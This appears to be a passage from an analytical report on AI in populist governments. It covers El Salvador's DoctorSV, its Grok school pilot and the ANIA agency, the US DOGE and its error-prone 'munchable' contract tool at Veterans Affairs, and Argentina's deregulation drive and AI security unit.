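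Bukele says he is building the best public health system in the world. The public evidence for this comes mainly from him and his partners, and both Google and CAF have an interest in the project's success. An article in The Lancet called the programme a "replicable model" for countries with few resources, but that is a judgement about its potential. To find out whether patients are healthier, researchers would have to compare missed diagnoses, hospital admissions and deaths among the app's users with those among similar patients who still see a doctor in person.

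Cybersecurity experts have warned that there is too little information to tell whether the app will protect medical records, and hackers broke into Salvadoran government systems several times in 2024.

Alvarado and Reyes also reported that on May 18, 2026, the government signed a contract with a company run by Erick Vega to store, transport and dispense prescription drugs for DoctorSV. Vega is a doctor who has been close to Bukele since 2012, and Bukele is godfather to one of his sons. According to the state's procurement system, companies had three and a half hours to submit bids before the 5 p.m. deadline on April 24. The government is paying for the programme's purchases and video-call staff with a $77 million loan.

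Fourteen companies managed to bid, so Vega's firm had competition, and friendship with the president does not prove the award was improper. The contract also covers drugs, not the AI system, which runs on Google's Gemini. Still, an audit office or prosecutor independent of Bukele would normally ask why the bidding window was so short. Vega did not respond to El Faro's request for comment.

### Grok in schools: the announcement and the pilot

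xAI (2025), the company of Elon Musk, who had led a cost-cutting drive in Washington earlier that year, announced a partnership with El Salvador on December 11. It promised to deploy its chatbot, Grok, in more than 5,000 public schools over the next two years, as a tutor that would adapt to the pace of each of over a million pupils. Bukele offered his country as "a testbed for innovation". The company said that the two sides would also produce new datasets and methods for using AI in classrooms elsewhere. It gave no price, and it did not say how anybody would measure what the children learned.

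By September 2026 the government had started on a much smaller scale than it had announced. Graterol reports in *Bukele apuesta por la inteligencia artificial para transformar la educación pública* that an AI initiative had begun in 171 schools. It combined technology with teacher training, new teaching methods and monitoring of pupils' progress. Even if all 171 schools were using Grok, they would be about 3 percent of the schools in the announcement, nine months into a two-year plan. On September 18 Bukele announced that another school had joined a pilot of AI tutors, and wrote that El Salvador would surprise the world again in a few years.

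Trying a tutor in some schools before buying it for all of them is sensible, so a slow start is not a bad sign. But it does mean that claims about a million pupils describe a plan. In Diario Co Latino's *Economía e IA* (2026), the critic Leonel Herrera says he thinks the whole subject is a distraction. He cites a consumer foundation's finding that 41.7 percent of Salvadorans have trouble affording food.

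Control over what the tutor teaches may matter more than the timetable. Bukele has banned what he calls "anti-family" messages from schools, and the authorities have removed material on gender. In August 2025 he made an army captain, Karla Trigueros, education minister, according to Infobae's *Bukele designa a una oficial del Ejército como nueva ministra de Educación* (2025). Parents and journalists can read a textbook, but a chatbot talks to each child separately, so a change in its instructions could go unnoticed. The company that runs the chatbot would also influence what it teaches. In July 2025, Grok posted praise of Hitler on Musk's social network after xAI altered its instructions.

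### ANIA: who appoints and dismisses its head

El Salvador's *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador, 2025), a law to promote AI, created the National Artificial Intelligence Agency (ANIA). Bukele proposed the bill through his economy minister, and the Assembly passed it on February 26, 2025. The law originally attached the agency to the presidency, as the law firm García & Bodán's *El Salvador will promote Artificial Intelligence with a new law* explains. An amendment that July made ANIA a decentralised body with its own assets and administrative, budgetary and technical autonomy, but it still deals with the rest of the government through the presidency.

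On paper, the agency now looks fairly independent. An executive director runs it for a five-year term, renewable once. The director must be over 30 and have worked in AI or a related field, and cannot be a minister, a judge of the higher courts or a close relative of the president, which rules out Bukele's brothers. The law lists seven grounds for dismissal, including conflict of interest, a criminal conviction and serious, proven neglect of duty, and gives the director a right to a hearing. Since the US Supreme Court's June 2026 decision on the Federal Trade Commission, ANIA's director has had more written protection against dismissal than the commission's members.

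These rules are weak because the president controls who applies them. He alone appoints the director, without a vote in the Assembly, and he also appoints the deputy who steps in when the director is absent. If he accuses the director of neglecting a duty, he conducts the hearing and decides the case himself. A director who thought the charge false could go to court, but Bukele's Assembly majority replaced the country's top judges in a single evening. ANIA has no board whose members could disagree with the director, and no seats for other parties.

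A fixed term protects an official mainly because presidents leave office. Alegria (2026), in *Ginger Luckey Gaetz se incorpora como asesora de la Agencia IA*, notes that Bukele has his party's nomination for a third term in 2027. If he keeps winning, he will choose every director.

The first director, Mario Flamenco, left without testing the protections against dismissal. He took office in June 2025 and resigned on July 1, 2026, about a year into his five-year term, to work on energy and infrastructure. Bit2Me News, a cryptocurrency company's site, had introduced him as a leading figure in the bitcoin community. Periódico Equilibrium's *Renuncia el director de la Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) quotes his farewell message, which said he would help turn "President Bukele's vision" into a lasting reality. Nothing suggests that anybody forced him out, but Bukele was unlikely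 to need to dismiss an official who saw his work as carrying out the president's vision.

Later that month Ginger Luckey Gaetz became an adviser to ANIA. She is married to Matt Gaetz, a former Republican congressman, and her brother Palmer Luckey founded the American weapons company Anduril.

The president also has influence over ANIA through its yearly budget, which the agency sends to the presidency for inclusion in the national budget before the Assembly votes. Under the law, ANIA can also charge for services, borrow, invest and accept private donations. Having its own income could make the agency less dependent on Bukele. However, the law does not specifically ban donations from AI companies, which would increase ANIA's dependence on the industry.

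### Promoter and supervisor at once

ANIA is the lead authority for promoting AI. It coordinates the state's AI projects, helps ministries adopt AI, runs training and works with schools on the curriculum. It also supervises AI developers' and users' compliance with the law. Deputies have backed a draft law that would make it the authority for robots too, according to Dinero's *Deputies support robotic technology law to promote innovation and development*.

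The two jobs conflict when a project the agency promoted goes wrong, because reporting the fault means admitting a mistake. The United States once had this problem with nuclear power. Its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress split the commission in 1974, partly because critics thought it was too lenient.

ANIA also has weak supervisory powers. The law allows it to report violations to whichever institution regulates the offender, but not to impose fines itself. ANIA's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la inteligencia artificial y tecnologías* (2025), the rules that Flamenco issued that August, describe supervision in more detail.

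An organisation that uses an AI system must register the system if it is the main basis for decisions that seriously affect people, such as diagnoses, loans, public benefits, hiring or large-scale grading. A company that only supplies a general-purpose model does not have to register, so a Salvadoran ministry might have to register when Google and xAI do not. DoctorSV might also be exempt if the government could show that its doctors, not the software, make the diagnoses.

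Users of registered systems must assess the risks, test for bias, and either obtain a certificate from an outside body or join a supervised trial. ANIA then checks that safeguards exist but does not review them in technical detail. If it finds a violation, it first gives the user advice and at least 60 days to fix the problem. It then issues a formal notice, followed by an order. Only serious, repeated violations go to another authority. In an emergency, ANIA can skip these steps.

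The rules also forbid ANIA to demand a system's source code, architecture, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or raw training data, or to make a company submit them to an outside audit. The agency may ask only for general descriptions, statistics, performance figures and declarations of compliance. Under such limits, an AGI authority could hardly find out whether a new model was dangerous.

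This approach has a reasonable defence. El Salvador has about six million people and no leading AI developer, and a company facing heavy demands there could go elsewhere. Accepting international standards spares firms from proving the same thing twice. Stacy Herbert, who directs the National Bitcoin Office, calls the country "the World's AI Sandbox" and says it chose progress while others built walls. The law also shields registered developers from liability for experiments they do not deploy commercially, and for other people's misuse if they took reasonable precautions.

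In return, citizens are entitled to know when an AI system makes or drives a decision about their access to a right or a service, to receive an explanation they can understand, and to appeal to a human who can reverse the decision. But ANIA's rules don't require anyone to notify people when the system supports policing or national security, where a mistake could put an innocent person in prison for years. The state's record gives little reassurance. In 2022 the Canadian research group Citizen Lab found Pegasus spyware on the phones of 35 Salvadoran journalists and activists. The group could not prove who was behind it, and the government denied responsibility.

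Outsiders can find little about how ANIA uses its powers. The law requires it to publicise its activities as widely as possible and to account for them every year. As of August 2026 it had no website, only pages on Instagram and Facebook, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### The decree of September 2026

In September 2026 the Assembly passed a decree giving ANIA influence over who gets public contracts. *Proyectos de IA tendrán contratación directa en El Salvador* (Alegria, 2026) reports that the decree, which Bukele again proposed through the economy minister, sets special purchasing rules for "national projects" in AI and robotics. These projects can include research, software, data centres and other infrastructure.

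ANIA decides by resolution which projects qualify. Once it approves a project, the state may, under certain conditions, contract directly with a supplier, without an open competition. The decree gives priority and public-utility status to the projects and to the purchases needed to plan, build, run and expand them. It also makes foreign specialists easier to hire, covers projects with foreign financing, and lets ANIA admit projects already under way.

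The obvious argument for direct contracts is speed. AI products change within months, and a ministry that spends a year on a tender may buy an obsolete one. Few local firms could build a data centre or a national tutoring system, so an open competition might attract only one serious bidder. Many countries allow direct contracts in such cases.

But even a poor tender leaves evidence. Journalists could question the DoctorSV pharmacy contract because a public system recorded when bidding closed and how many companies took part. A direct contract has no losing bidders to complain and no bidding deadline to examine. Public information about state projects is already scarce. Diario Co Latino's *Acción Ciudadana alerta retroceso en transparencia de proyectos de infraestructura* (2026) reports that only 15 percent of the information that should be available on public infrastructure projects meets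 the standard.

The decree also worsens the conflict between ANIA's two jobs. For example, the agency might class an AI system for hospitals as a national project, and a ministry might buy it directly from a foreign company. If the system then misjudged patients' risks, ANIA would have to investigate a product it had chosen for special treatment. Its director would have to report the failure to other authorities while serving a president who had appointed him and promised the public that the system would work.

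## The Department of Government Efficiency, 2025 to 2026

Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. He did not involve Congress, whereas Bukele had founded his AI agency through a legislature he controlled. Trump put Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, in charge of DOGE. Over the next few months, Musk's engineers gained access to the computer systems of many federal agencies, cancelled contracts and grants, and pushed out staff, sometimes with the help of language models.

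### A department in name only

Only Congress can create a federal department, so Trump took over an existing office, the US Digital Service, which Barack Obama had set up to improve government websites and software. Trump's order, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025), renamed it the US DOGE Service, within the Executive Office of the President. The order also created a temporary organisation inside the service that was due to end on July 4, 2026. One administrator ran both and reported to the White House chief of staff.

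Every agency head had 30 days to set up a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a leader, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. Formally, the team members were the agency's own employees.

The order's stated purpose was to modernise federal technology, and it did not mention dismissing staff or closing agencies. Its most important clause required agency heads to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records, software systems, and IT systems", as far as the law allowed. Another clause overrode earlier executive orders and regulations that might block this access. A similar order would give the president's staff access to much of an AGI authority's work. Test results that the authority had classified would be exempt, but its personnel files and most of its correspondence with AI companies would not.

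The cuts came with two further orders in February. The White House's *Implementing The President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Workforce Optimization Initiative* (2025) covered staff, and the other order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025), covered contracts, grants and loans.

Musk was a special government employee, a status that lets outsiders work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. The political scientist Allison Stanger points out in *Efficiency − or empire?* that he could now influence several agencies that had restrained his companies. The road safety regulator had investigated Tesla's Autopilot, for instance, and environmental rules had limited SpaceX. In February 2025 the White House told a court that Musk was not DOGE's administrator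 and had no formal power to make decisions, although Trump had publicly presented him as its leader. This left Musk's role less clear to the public than that of Babiš, who openly ran a ministry while he owned Agrofert.

### Access before any vote

A president who wants to shrink an agency normally asks Congress to change its budget or powers, and committees hold hearings before a vote. DOGE started by getting access to the agencies' computers, which let it act before Congress had discussed the changes.

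At the Treasury, the team wanted access to the system that makes most federal payments. David Lebryk, the department's most senior career official, left at the end of January after a dispute over that access, and the new Treasury secretary granted it. Stanger relays reports that team members could alter the system's software and records. The Treasury described their access as read-only, then admitted that one engineer had mistakenly been given brief permission to make changes.

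The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources office, gave DOGE the records of millions of employees. In late January more than 2 million federal workers received an email titled "Fork in the Road", which offered them paid leave if they agreed to resign later in the year. Musk had sent Twitter's staff a similar message with the same title after he bought the company in 2022. At the Social Security Administration, DOGE gained access to databases with personal information on all Americans, living and dead. It did not find the fraud Musk had said was there, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026).

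Many officials did not know whether to take orders from Trump's appointees or from DOGE's aides, some of whom were too young to have finished college. *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026) quotes an Interior Department employee who said at the time, "This feels like a coup."

### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics. The February order gave it 30 days to review its contracts, which numbered 76,000 by its own count. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer and founder of the e-commerce company Gumroad, joined DOGE's team there on March 17, 2025. He had no experience in health care or government and no formal training in AI. By the next day he had written a program, with an AI's help, to find contracts the department could cancel, which he labelled "munchable". The investigative newsroom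 ProPublica obtained the code and the list it produced, and showed them to half a dozen experts.

The program ran each contract through a language model twice. The first time, the model extracted facts such as the contract number and the total value. The second time, it decided whether the contract was "munchable" and gave a reason. Both times it received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, which in a federal contract contain little more than summary information. OpenAI already sold models that could process over 50 times as much text, but Lavingia had to use an older one that the VA had under contract.

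On its first pass, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases it had an outdated version of the contract, and in others it picked an unrelated number off the page. An ordinary program could have looked up the correct values in a public database.

The second pass depended on instructions that were hard to apply. The model was supposed to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and mark work that VA staff could do themselves, consultants who were not "necessary", "soft services", and anything to do with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The instructions did not define DEI or explain what made a consultant necessary. The model also had to judge whether the price was reasonable, although it had no list of normal prices. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies governments'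 use of AI, told ProPublica that judging which jobs could move in-house requires a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and the available staff.

The model's opening instructions, which appear in the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*, were to classify "healthcare IT infrastructure directly supporting patient care" as not munchable. The model still marked several contracts for VA offices' internet connections as munchable. Its explanation was that connectivity was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and that staff could probably provide it.

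In another case the model found no information and entered "not found" in every field, then marked the contract because there was no evidence that it involved essential care. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. A better-designed program would have set aside any contract it could not interpret for a person to read. Lavingia thought some of the instructions came from a session where a colleague had complained that the script was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that the only corrections for earlier mistakes concerned contracts the model had failed to mark.

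The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts, over 500 of them because VA staff could supposedly take over the work. The VA had a hiring freeze at the time and was planning to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 employees.

Lavingia defended the process but not the program, telling ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said he had given VA employees the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, that they had corrected the wrong values, and that nobody had cancelled a contract without human review. A VA spokesman said contracting experts and senior staff had reviewed each decision, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent".

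It is hard to know how thorough that review was. Many employees could not tell who made the final decisions. In an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, some had only a few hours to defend a contract in 255 characters or fewer. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, but this does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations. Two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

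The public knows more about this tool than about DOGE's other tools, largely because Lavingia published its code with Musk's approval. DOGE dismissed him after he gave a magazine interview about his work.

### Grants, regulations and staff emails

DOGE staff also used ChatGPT and lists of DEI keywords to choose which grants to end, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). At the National Endowment for the Humanities, they gave the chatbot short descriptions of grants and asked whether each one related at all to DEI. In May 2026 a federal judge ruled the mass terminations unlawful and found that DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics. A better model might have saved the ceiling lifts, but it would not have made these terminations lawful, because the problem was the question staff asked it.

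*DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government*, published on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, describes an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" that DOGE meant to use to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. The software would mark rules that no statute required, and officials would check the results and repeal the marked rules. Repealing a rule takes longer than marking it, because an agency usually has to publish the proposed repeal, consider public comments and give reasons that a court will accept.

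The White House boasts of cutting 129 regulations for every new one. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, concluded that this "has not actually translated into governing less". Wayne Crews, a fellow there, told Bogardus and Waldman that statutes, civil service rules and litigation protect much of the administrative state, and that lasting reform would have to change those.

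The evidence of AI use is weakest for staff emails. In February 2025 Musk demanded that federal employees list what they had done that week and said failing to answer would count as resigning. NBC News reported that officials planned to have a language model read the answers and judge whether each job was needed. Musk said the emails were only meant to check that employees could reply. There is no good public evidence that a model ever ranked anyone. MPR News (2025) reported that several agencies had stopped asking for weekly updates by June.

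### Savings, staff and spending

Musk first promised to cut $2 trillion from a federal budget of about $7 trillion a year. He later halved the goal, and DOGE missed that too, according to *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (Mion, 2026). In its final count, DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion, about 3 percent of one year's budget. *DOGE Got Audited, and the Receipts Were a Mess* (Burgat, 2026) attributes about $110 billion of this to contracts, grants and leases, and the rest to staff cuts, regulatory changes and lower interest payments.

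The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, checked the $110 billion. GAO's *DOGE WALL OF RECEIPTS* (2026), named after the web page where DOGE listed its savings, found that DOGE had not used its own stated method for most of the contract savings. For 96 percent of the grant savings, DOGE had not given enough information for anyone to check the method. Of the 264 leases on the page, 108 were already being terminated when Trump created DOGE. The page also credited DOGE with saving $1.7 billion on a contract for computer services at military clinics and hospitals, but nobody had cancelled or reduced that contract.

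Fortune (2025) cites a Politico analysis of another error, in which the department based its claimed savings on the most that a contract allowed the government to spend. If an agency may order up to $100 million of software but has ordered only $10 million, cancelling the contract cannot save $100 million. GAO found possible savings in some of the contracts it examined, so the true total is probably above zero, but no official body has established the figure. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told Congress that he planned no closing report.

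The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, estimates the economic cost of cuts by DOGE and the rest of the administration at more than $165 billion. That figure includes the lost benefits of cancelled grants as well as severance pay and rehiring, so it cannot simply be subtracted from the savings.

The fall in staff is much better documented. More than 260,000 federal employees left in 2025, according to budget office figures in FOX LA's *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy*. That is roughly one in nine of about 2.3 million civilian workers, before counting new hires. Close to 140,000 accepted the offer to resign later with pay. DOGE did not cause all the departures, since the total also reflects the hiring freeze and early retirements.

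Total federal spending still rose. Most of the budget goes on pensions, health care, defence and interest, and a president cannot cut much of that without Congress. By July 2026 agencies were also planning to hire again.

### The courts

Judges ruled on DOGE's work many times, often long after DOGE had got what it wanted. The table lists the main disputes over data, grants and DOGE's own records.

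| Dispute | Early outcome | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury payment systems | A judge restricted access in February 2025 | A judge dismissed the case in September |
| Social Security data | A judge blocked access, but the Supreme Court allowed it in June 2025 | The case continues |
| Personnel records at OPM | A judge limited DOGE's access in June 2025, months after it began | The judge ruled in October that the disclosure was illegal |
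| Terminated grants | DOGE ended them in 2025 | A judge ruled in May that the terminations were illegal |
| DOGE's own records | The administration resisted disclosure | The Supreme Court agreed in October to hear the case |

The Treasury case ended in the administration's favor. According to *One of the Original DOGE Court Battles Just Ended* (Moore, 2026), published on the conservative site RedState, the judge cited DOGE's end and a lack of evidence that anyone had withheld payments. The argument based on DOGE's end failed in the Social Security case, where Judge Ellen Lipton Hollander wrote in June 2026 that DOGE, like a company that goes out of business, could not escape responsibility for its conduct "simply by reaching its expiration date".

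The OPM ruling shows the limits of winning in court after data has been disclosed. The judge will decide the remedy later, according to Mario Trujillo's *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group on the plaintiffs' side. Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want DOGE's agents to delete any copies they still have. A court can order an agency to reinstate an official, but it cannot easily make people forget what they have read or prove that no copy survives. This would be a serious problem for an AGI authority that held companies' secrets or details of dangerous capabilities.

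### One agency abolished, another nearly closed

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had more than 10,000 staff and spent roughly $40 billion a year on foreign aid. A 1998 law recognised it as an independent agency, so abolishing it legally would have required an act of Congress. Trump froze foreign aid on the first day of his second term. On the first weekend of February 2025, DOGE staff demanded access to USAID's secure systems, and the administration put two security officials who resisted on leave. Musk wrote that he had spent the weekend "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". The headquarters closed to staff that Monday.

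In March a judge found that Musk and DOGE had probably violated the constitution, but an appeals court let the shutdown of USAID continue. By then Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced the end of 83 percent of the agency's programmes. The State Department took over the rest on July 1. Congress cancelled about $8 billion in foreign aid that month, after the agency had in practice closed.

USAID's functions mostly lapsed, whereas Mexico's government kept nearly all the functions of the agencies it abolished. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that children in Congo died waiting for medicines after the cuts to USAID, and that health organisations in Africa said the cuts had slowed the response to an Ebola outbreak. Musk denies that any child died.

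DOGE turned next to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises banks and other lenders. DOGE staff arrived in early February 2025, and Musk posted "CFPB RIP". Vought became acting director, told employees to stop nearly all work, and asked the Federal Reserve for no new money, as Mick Mulvaney had done in 2018. In April the bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 staff. A judge blocked this within days, and the case was still before the appeals court at the end of the year.

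The administration then argued that the bureau could not lawfully draw any money because the Federal Reserve was running at a loss. A judge rejected that argument in December, and Vought requested $145 million in January 2026. The bureau survived in a much weaker state. Congress had also nearly halved its funding cap in July 2025.

Populists do not always prefer to capture agencies. Trump could have used USAID's money to reward friendly governments and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's powers to threaten hostile banks, but he tried to close both. Neither agency offered him much that he could not get elsewhere. His supporters disliked foreign aid, and most of the people who depended on it could not vote in the United States. The bureau mostly restrained businesses, including Musk's social network X, which had just announced a payments service with Visa. The bureau had recently claimed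 the power to supervise large payment apps. Closing a regulator can thus give an industry what it would otherwise seek by capturing the regulator.

An AGI authority might look more useful to a president than either. But if it only tested models and published warnings, it would be more like the consumer bureau, because companies would bear its costs and few voters would notice if it closed.

### The break with Musk

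Musk's authority depended on Trump's favour, and cabinet members resented it. An addendum to DOGE's agreement with the Environmental Protection Agency eventually stated that DOGE employees there reported to the agency's administrator. Musk left at the end of May 2025, when his 130-day term ended.

Within a week, Musk called Trump's tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination" because it would increase the deficit. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that the final law would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, far more than DOGE claimed to have saved. Trump threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which carried American astronauts to the space station, but he reversed himself within hours. In July he announced a new political party.

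Bolsonaro lost little when he dismissed Mandetta, his popular health minister, because Mandetta took no part of the health service with him. Trump could not simply replace Musk, who owned a spacecraft the government needed. A president who relied on one company's AI to run the government would have the same problem. Trump and Musk's falling-out did not last long, since both had a great deal to lose. They appeared together at a memorial service in September, and Musk attended a White House dinner in November.

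### What remained after July 4, 2026

By November 2025 DOGE had stopped working as a unit. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, told Reuters that it "doesn't exist", then added that it might lack central leadership but that its principles were "alive and well". The temporary organisation legally expired on July 4, 2026. The renamed US DOGE Service continued, and the White House requested $35 million for it.

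Nearly two dozen people DOGE had hired or vetted were still in government that month, according to a Washington Post analysis. Gavin Kliger was the Pentagon's chief data officer. Jeremy Lewin, who had overseen much of USAID's closure, directed the State Department's foreign aid. Others had joined the National Design Studio, a White House office of about 100 people that redesigns government websites. The government says every DOGE member has left Social Security, while the plaintiffs say two senior officials linked to the group are still there.

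Some of DOGE's technical work was useful. The government used to process its employees' retirements on paper and store the files in a former mine in Pennsylvania. DOGE's engineers built a website to replace the forms, and in June 2026 the Office of Personnel Management announced that it would stop sending paper to the mine.

New links between databases may matter more. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security, with DOGE's help, connected Social Security records to a system for checking citizenship, and several states began running their voter lists through it. Such a link can outlast the team that built it, and a later government can use it for purposes nobody discussed when it was created.

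### Was DOGE technocratic?

DOGE fits Guasti and Buštíková's description of technocratic populism in several ways. Trump chose the experts himself, and they answered to him rather than to Congress. He and Musk used their reputation as businessmen against officials they accused of waste and fraud. Eryk Salvaggio (2025), in *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, made much the same diagnosis in DOGE's third week, though without using the term "technocratic populism". He argued that DOGE used the promise of AI to avoid the "debate, deliberation, and consensus" through which Congress decides what to fund. In his view, the AI only had to look like a plausible replacement for officials until they were gone, whether or not it worked.

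The VA tool supports part of Salvaggio's argument, since an unreliable program still produced a list that people acted on or might have acted on. But Salvaggio also expected failing AI systems to cause a national crisis that only technology companies could fix. The failures so far have been more ordinary, and agencies have dealt with them partly by rehiring people.

DOGE's staff often lacked the knowledge that technocracy requires. Elaine Kamarck ran President Clinton's reform of the federal government in the 1990s, which cut about 400,000 jobs over several years, with a law from Congress to pay for voluntary departures. She says the retreat from the $2 trillion target showed that DOGE's leaders "didn't know what they were doing", in a Guardian article excerpted in The Jackpot's *'They Sowed Chaos to No Avail'*. Lavingia knew how to write software but not which services a hospital needs.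 DOGE was therefore technocratic in the authority it claimed but much less so in its methods. The Five Star Movement made a similar claim to authority when its leader preferred a housewife's judgement to that of Monti's finance minister.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think some of DOGE's confidence came from ideas about AGI. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they describe a common picture of bureaucracy as a machine for carrying out the leader's orders, in which each layer of officials distorts those orders. Anyone who believes this will expect AGI to remove the distortion by obeying exactly. One of the two scholars asked somebody close to DOGE whether dismissing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs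 anyway.

Dean Ball, who later drafted much of the administration's AI Action Plan, observed in 2025 that AI agents would soon carry out a chief executive's commands in unison, just as Republicans were advancing the theory of the "unitary executive". Under that theory, the president controls the whole executive branch.

Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials do more than pass on orders. Agencies have conflicting goals, and officials at every level have to settle the conflicts. In the 1930s, for example, the Works Progress Administration had to choose between projects that would stimulate the economy and projects that would help the unemployed immediately. As with France's retirement age, no calculation can settle such a choice. The VA faced the same kind of choice, between cheaper administration and more support for nurses. AI has improved quickly since Lavingia wrote his program. A current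 model could read every contract in full, but somebody would still have to decide what the department should give up.

Their argument is less secure as an account of what caused DOGE. It rests on one conversation and on the writings of people around the administration, and they acknowledge many overlapping causes. Farrell, in a comment on the paper reposted by Lambert in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, says he would be startled to learn that Vought had been reading the technologists' manifestos. Vought had wanted to shrink the civil service for years and did not need a theory of AGI to do it.

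A post on Schneier's blog argues for judging the technology separately from the people who used it. AI could have translated government services for people who speak little English, or done a first review of the documents in disability claims, where about 30,000 Americans die each year waiting for a decision. In a modest example of this, a VA pilot decided 3 percent of recent disability claims in under 30 days, compared with an average of 130. The post recommends published rules for each use, as in Canada, and independent inspectors to enforce them. But Trump had dismissed many of the inspectors general in his first week, so the argument defends AI but offers little reassurance to people whose government has removed the inspectors.

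DOGE's defenders cite the 2024 election, which Trump won after announcing during the campaign that Musk would lead an efficiency commission. A White House spokesman told Bogardus and Waldman that voters had given Trump "a clear mandate to eliminate waste, fraud and abuse". The officials who write regulations or award contracts are unelected, and most are hard to dismiss, so the defenders argue that voters cannot change what these officials do unless the president can. Ron Sanders, a former senior personnel official, adds that some of the hard questions have to come from an outsider, though he thinks career staff are needed to answer them.

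This is a serious argument for cutting programmes over which the president has discretion. It is weaker for USAID, because the same voters had elected the Congress that funded it, and Trump's party controlled both chambers and could have voted to close it first. To hold a government accountable, voters also need to be able to find out what it did. DOGE never published a list of its staff and did not respond to GAO's requests for information. By the time the Supreme Court took up a watchdog group's attempt to get information from DOGE, DOGE had officially ceased to exist (CBS News, *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid to access DOGE records*).

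## Argentina, the imitators of DOGE, and governments that are not populist

Javier Milei was already cutting the Argentine state a year before DOGE existed. His emblem was a chainsaw, and in February 2025 he handed one to Musk on stage near Washington. Milei is an economist who won the presidency in late 2023 by campaigning against *la casta*, the political class, so most definitions would count him as a populist. But his party held only about 15 percent of the seats in the lower house, and he had much less power than Bukele to push other institutions aside.

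### Milei's borrowed powers

Ten days after taking office, Milei issued an emergency decree of 366 articles. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that admires his reforms, points out that Congress can review such decrees and allowed this one to stand. The Senate voted against it in March 2024, but the lower house did not, and both chambers must reject a decree to overturn it.

Milei needed Congress's approval for much of the rest of his program. In June 2024 it passed a shortened version of his main bill, the Ley Bases, which let the government deregulate by decree for one year. A Ministry of Deregulation opened the next month under Federico Sturzenegger, an economist who had run the central bank under Macri. Sturzenegger kept a clock in his office that showed the deadline, and said he would not ask for more time, according to El Cronista.

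In August 2025 both chambers of Congress rejected several of the resulting decrees, including one that dissolved the national roads agency and another that took autonomy away from the institutes for agricultural and industrial technology. Milei gave way on these decrees, but he resisted the following month when Congress overrode his veto of a disability law. His government published the law but suspended it until legislators said where the money would come from.

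It is hard to say how much Sturzenegger deregulated, partly because people count different things. The Ministerio de Desregulación y Transformación del Estado's *Análisis de la desregulación implementada* (2025) lists 348 legal instruments by July 4, 2025. In the Cato Institute's *Inside Argentina’s Deregulation Revolution with Federico Sturzenegger*, he claims 15,000 deregulations in two years. Journalists at Chequeado and elDiarioAR tried to measure the changes' impact. Última Hora's *Milei's Deregulation Agenda* (2025) reports their finding that about six in ten had a moderate or low impact, 28 percent had a high one, and judges had stalled the remaining 12 percent.

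The ministry reported 34,280 dismissals and ended contracts by late 2024, according to the Buenos Aires Times. The government also made state employees sit an exam, and 96 percent of the first group passed. That may mean the staff were better than Milei had suggested, or that the exam was easy.

Milei chose Sturzenegger and used his expertise against the political class, as other technocratic populists have done with their experts. But Sturzenegger had drawn up much of the programme for Patricia Bullrich, the candidate of the conventional right, whom Milei beat in the first round. So the plan could be written without a populist, though carrying it out may have required one.

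Sturzenegger also has little interest in making the state run better. He told Cato that Macri had a Ministry of Modernisation but that "the state never modernizes". He was still minister in 2026. AS/COA's *Buenos Aires 2026* (2026) reports his figure of 7.5 percent economic growth between December 2023 and May 2026. That is about 3 percent a year, and the effect of deregulation is hard to separate from that of lower inflation.

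### The unit that would predict crimes

Bullrich became Milei's security minister, and in July 2024 she created an Artificial Intelligence Unit Applied to Security by ministerial resolution, which needed no vote in Congress. The stated justification for such units is "rationality and efficiency" (Boletín Oficial, 2024). The unit's tasks include patrolling social networks and the dark web, according to World Law Group's *Argentina creates the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security* (2024). It was also supposed to run facial recognition on live camera images and apply machine learning to old crime data to predict future crimes.

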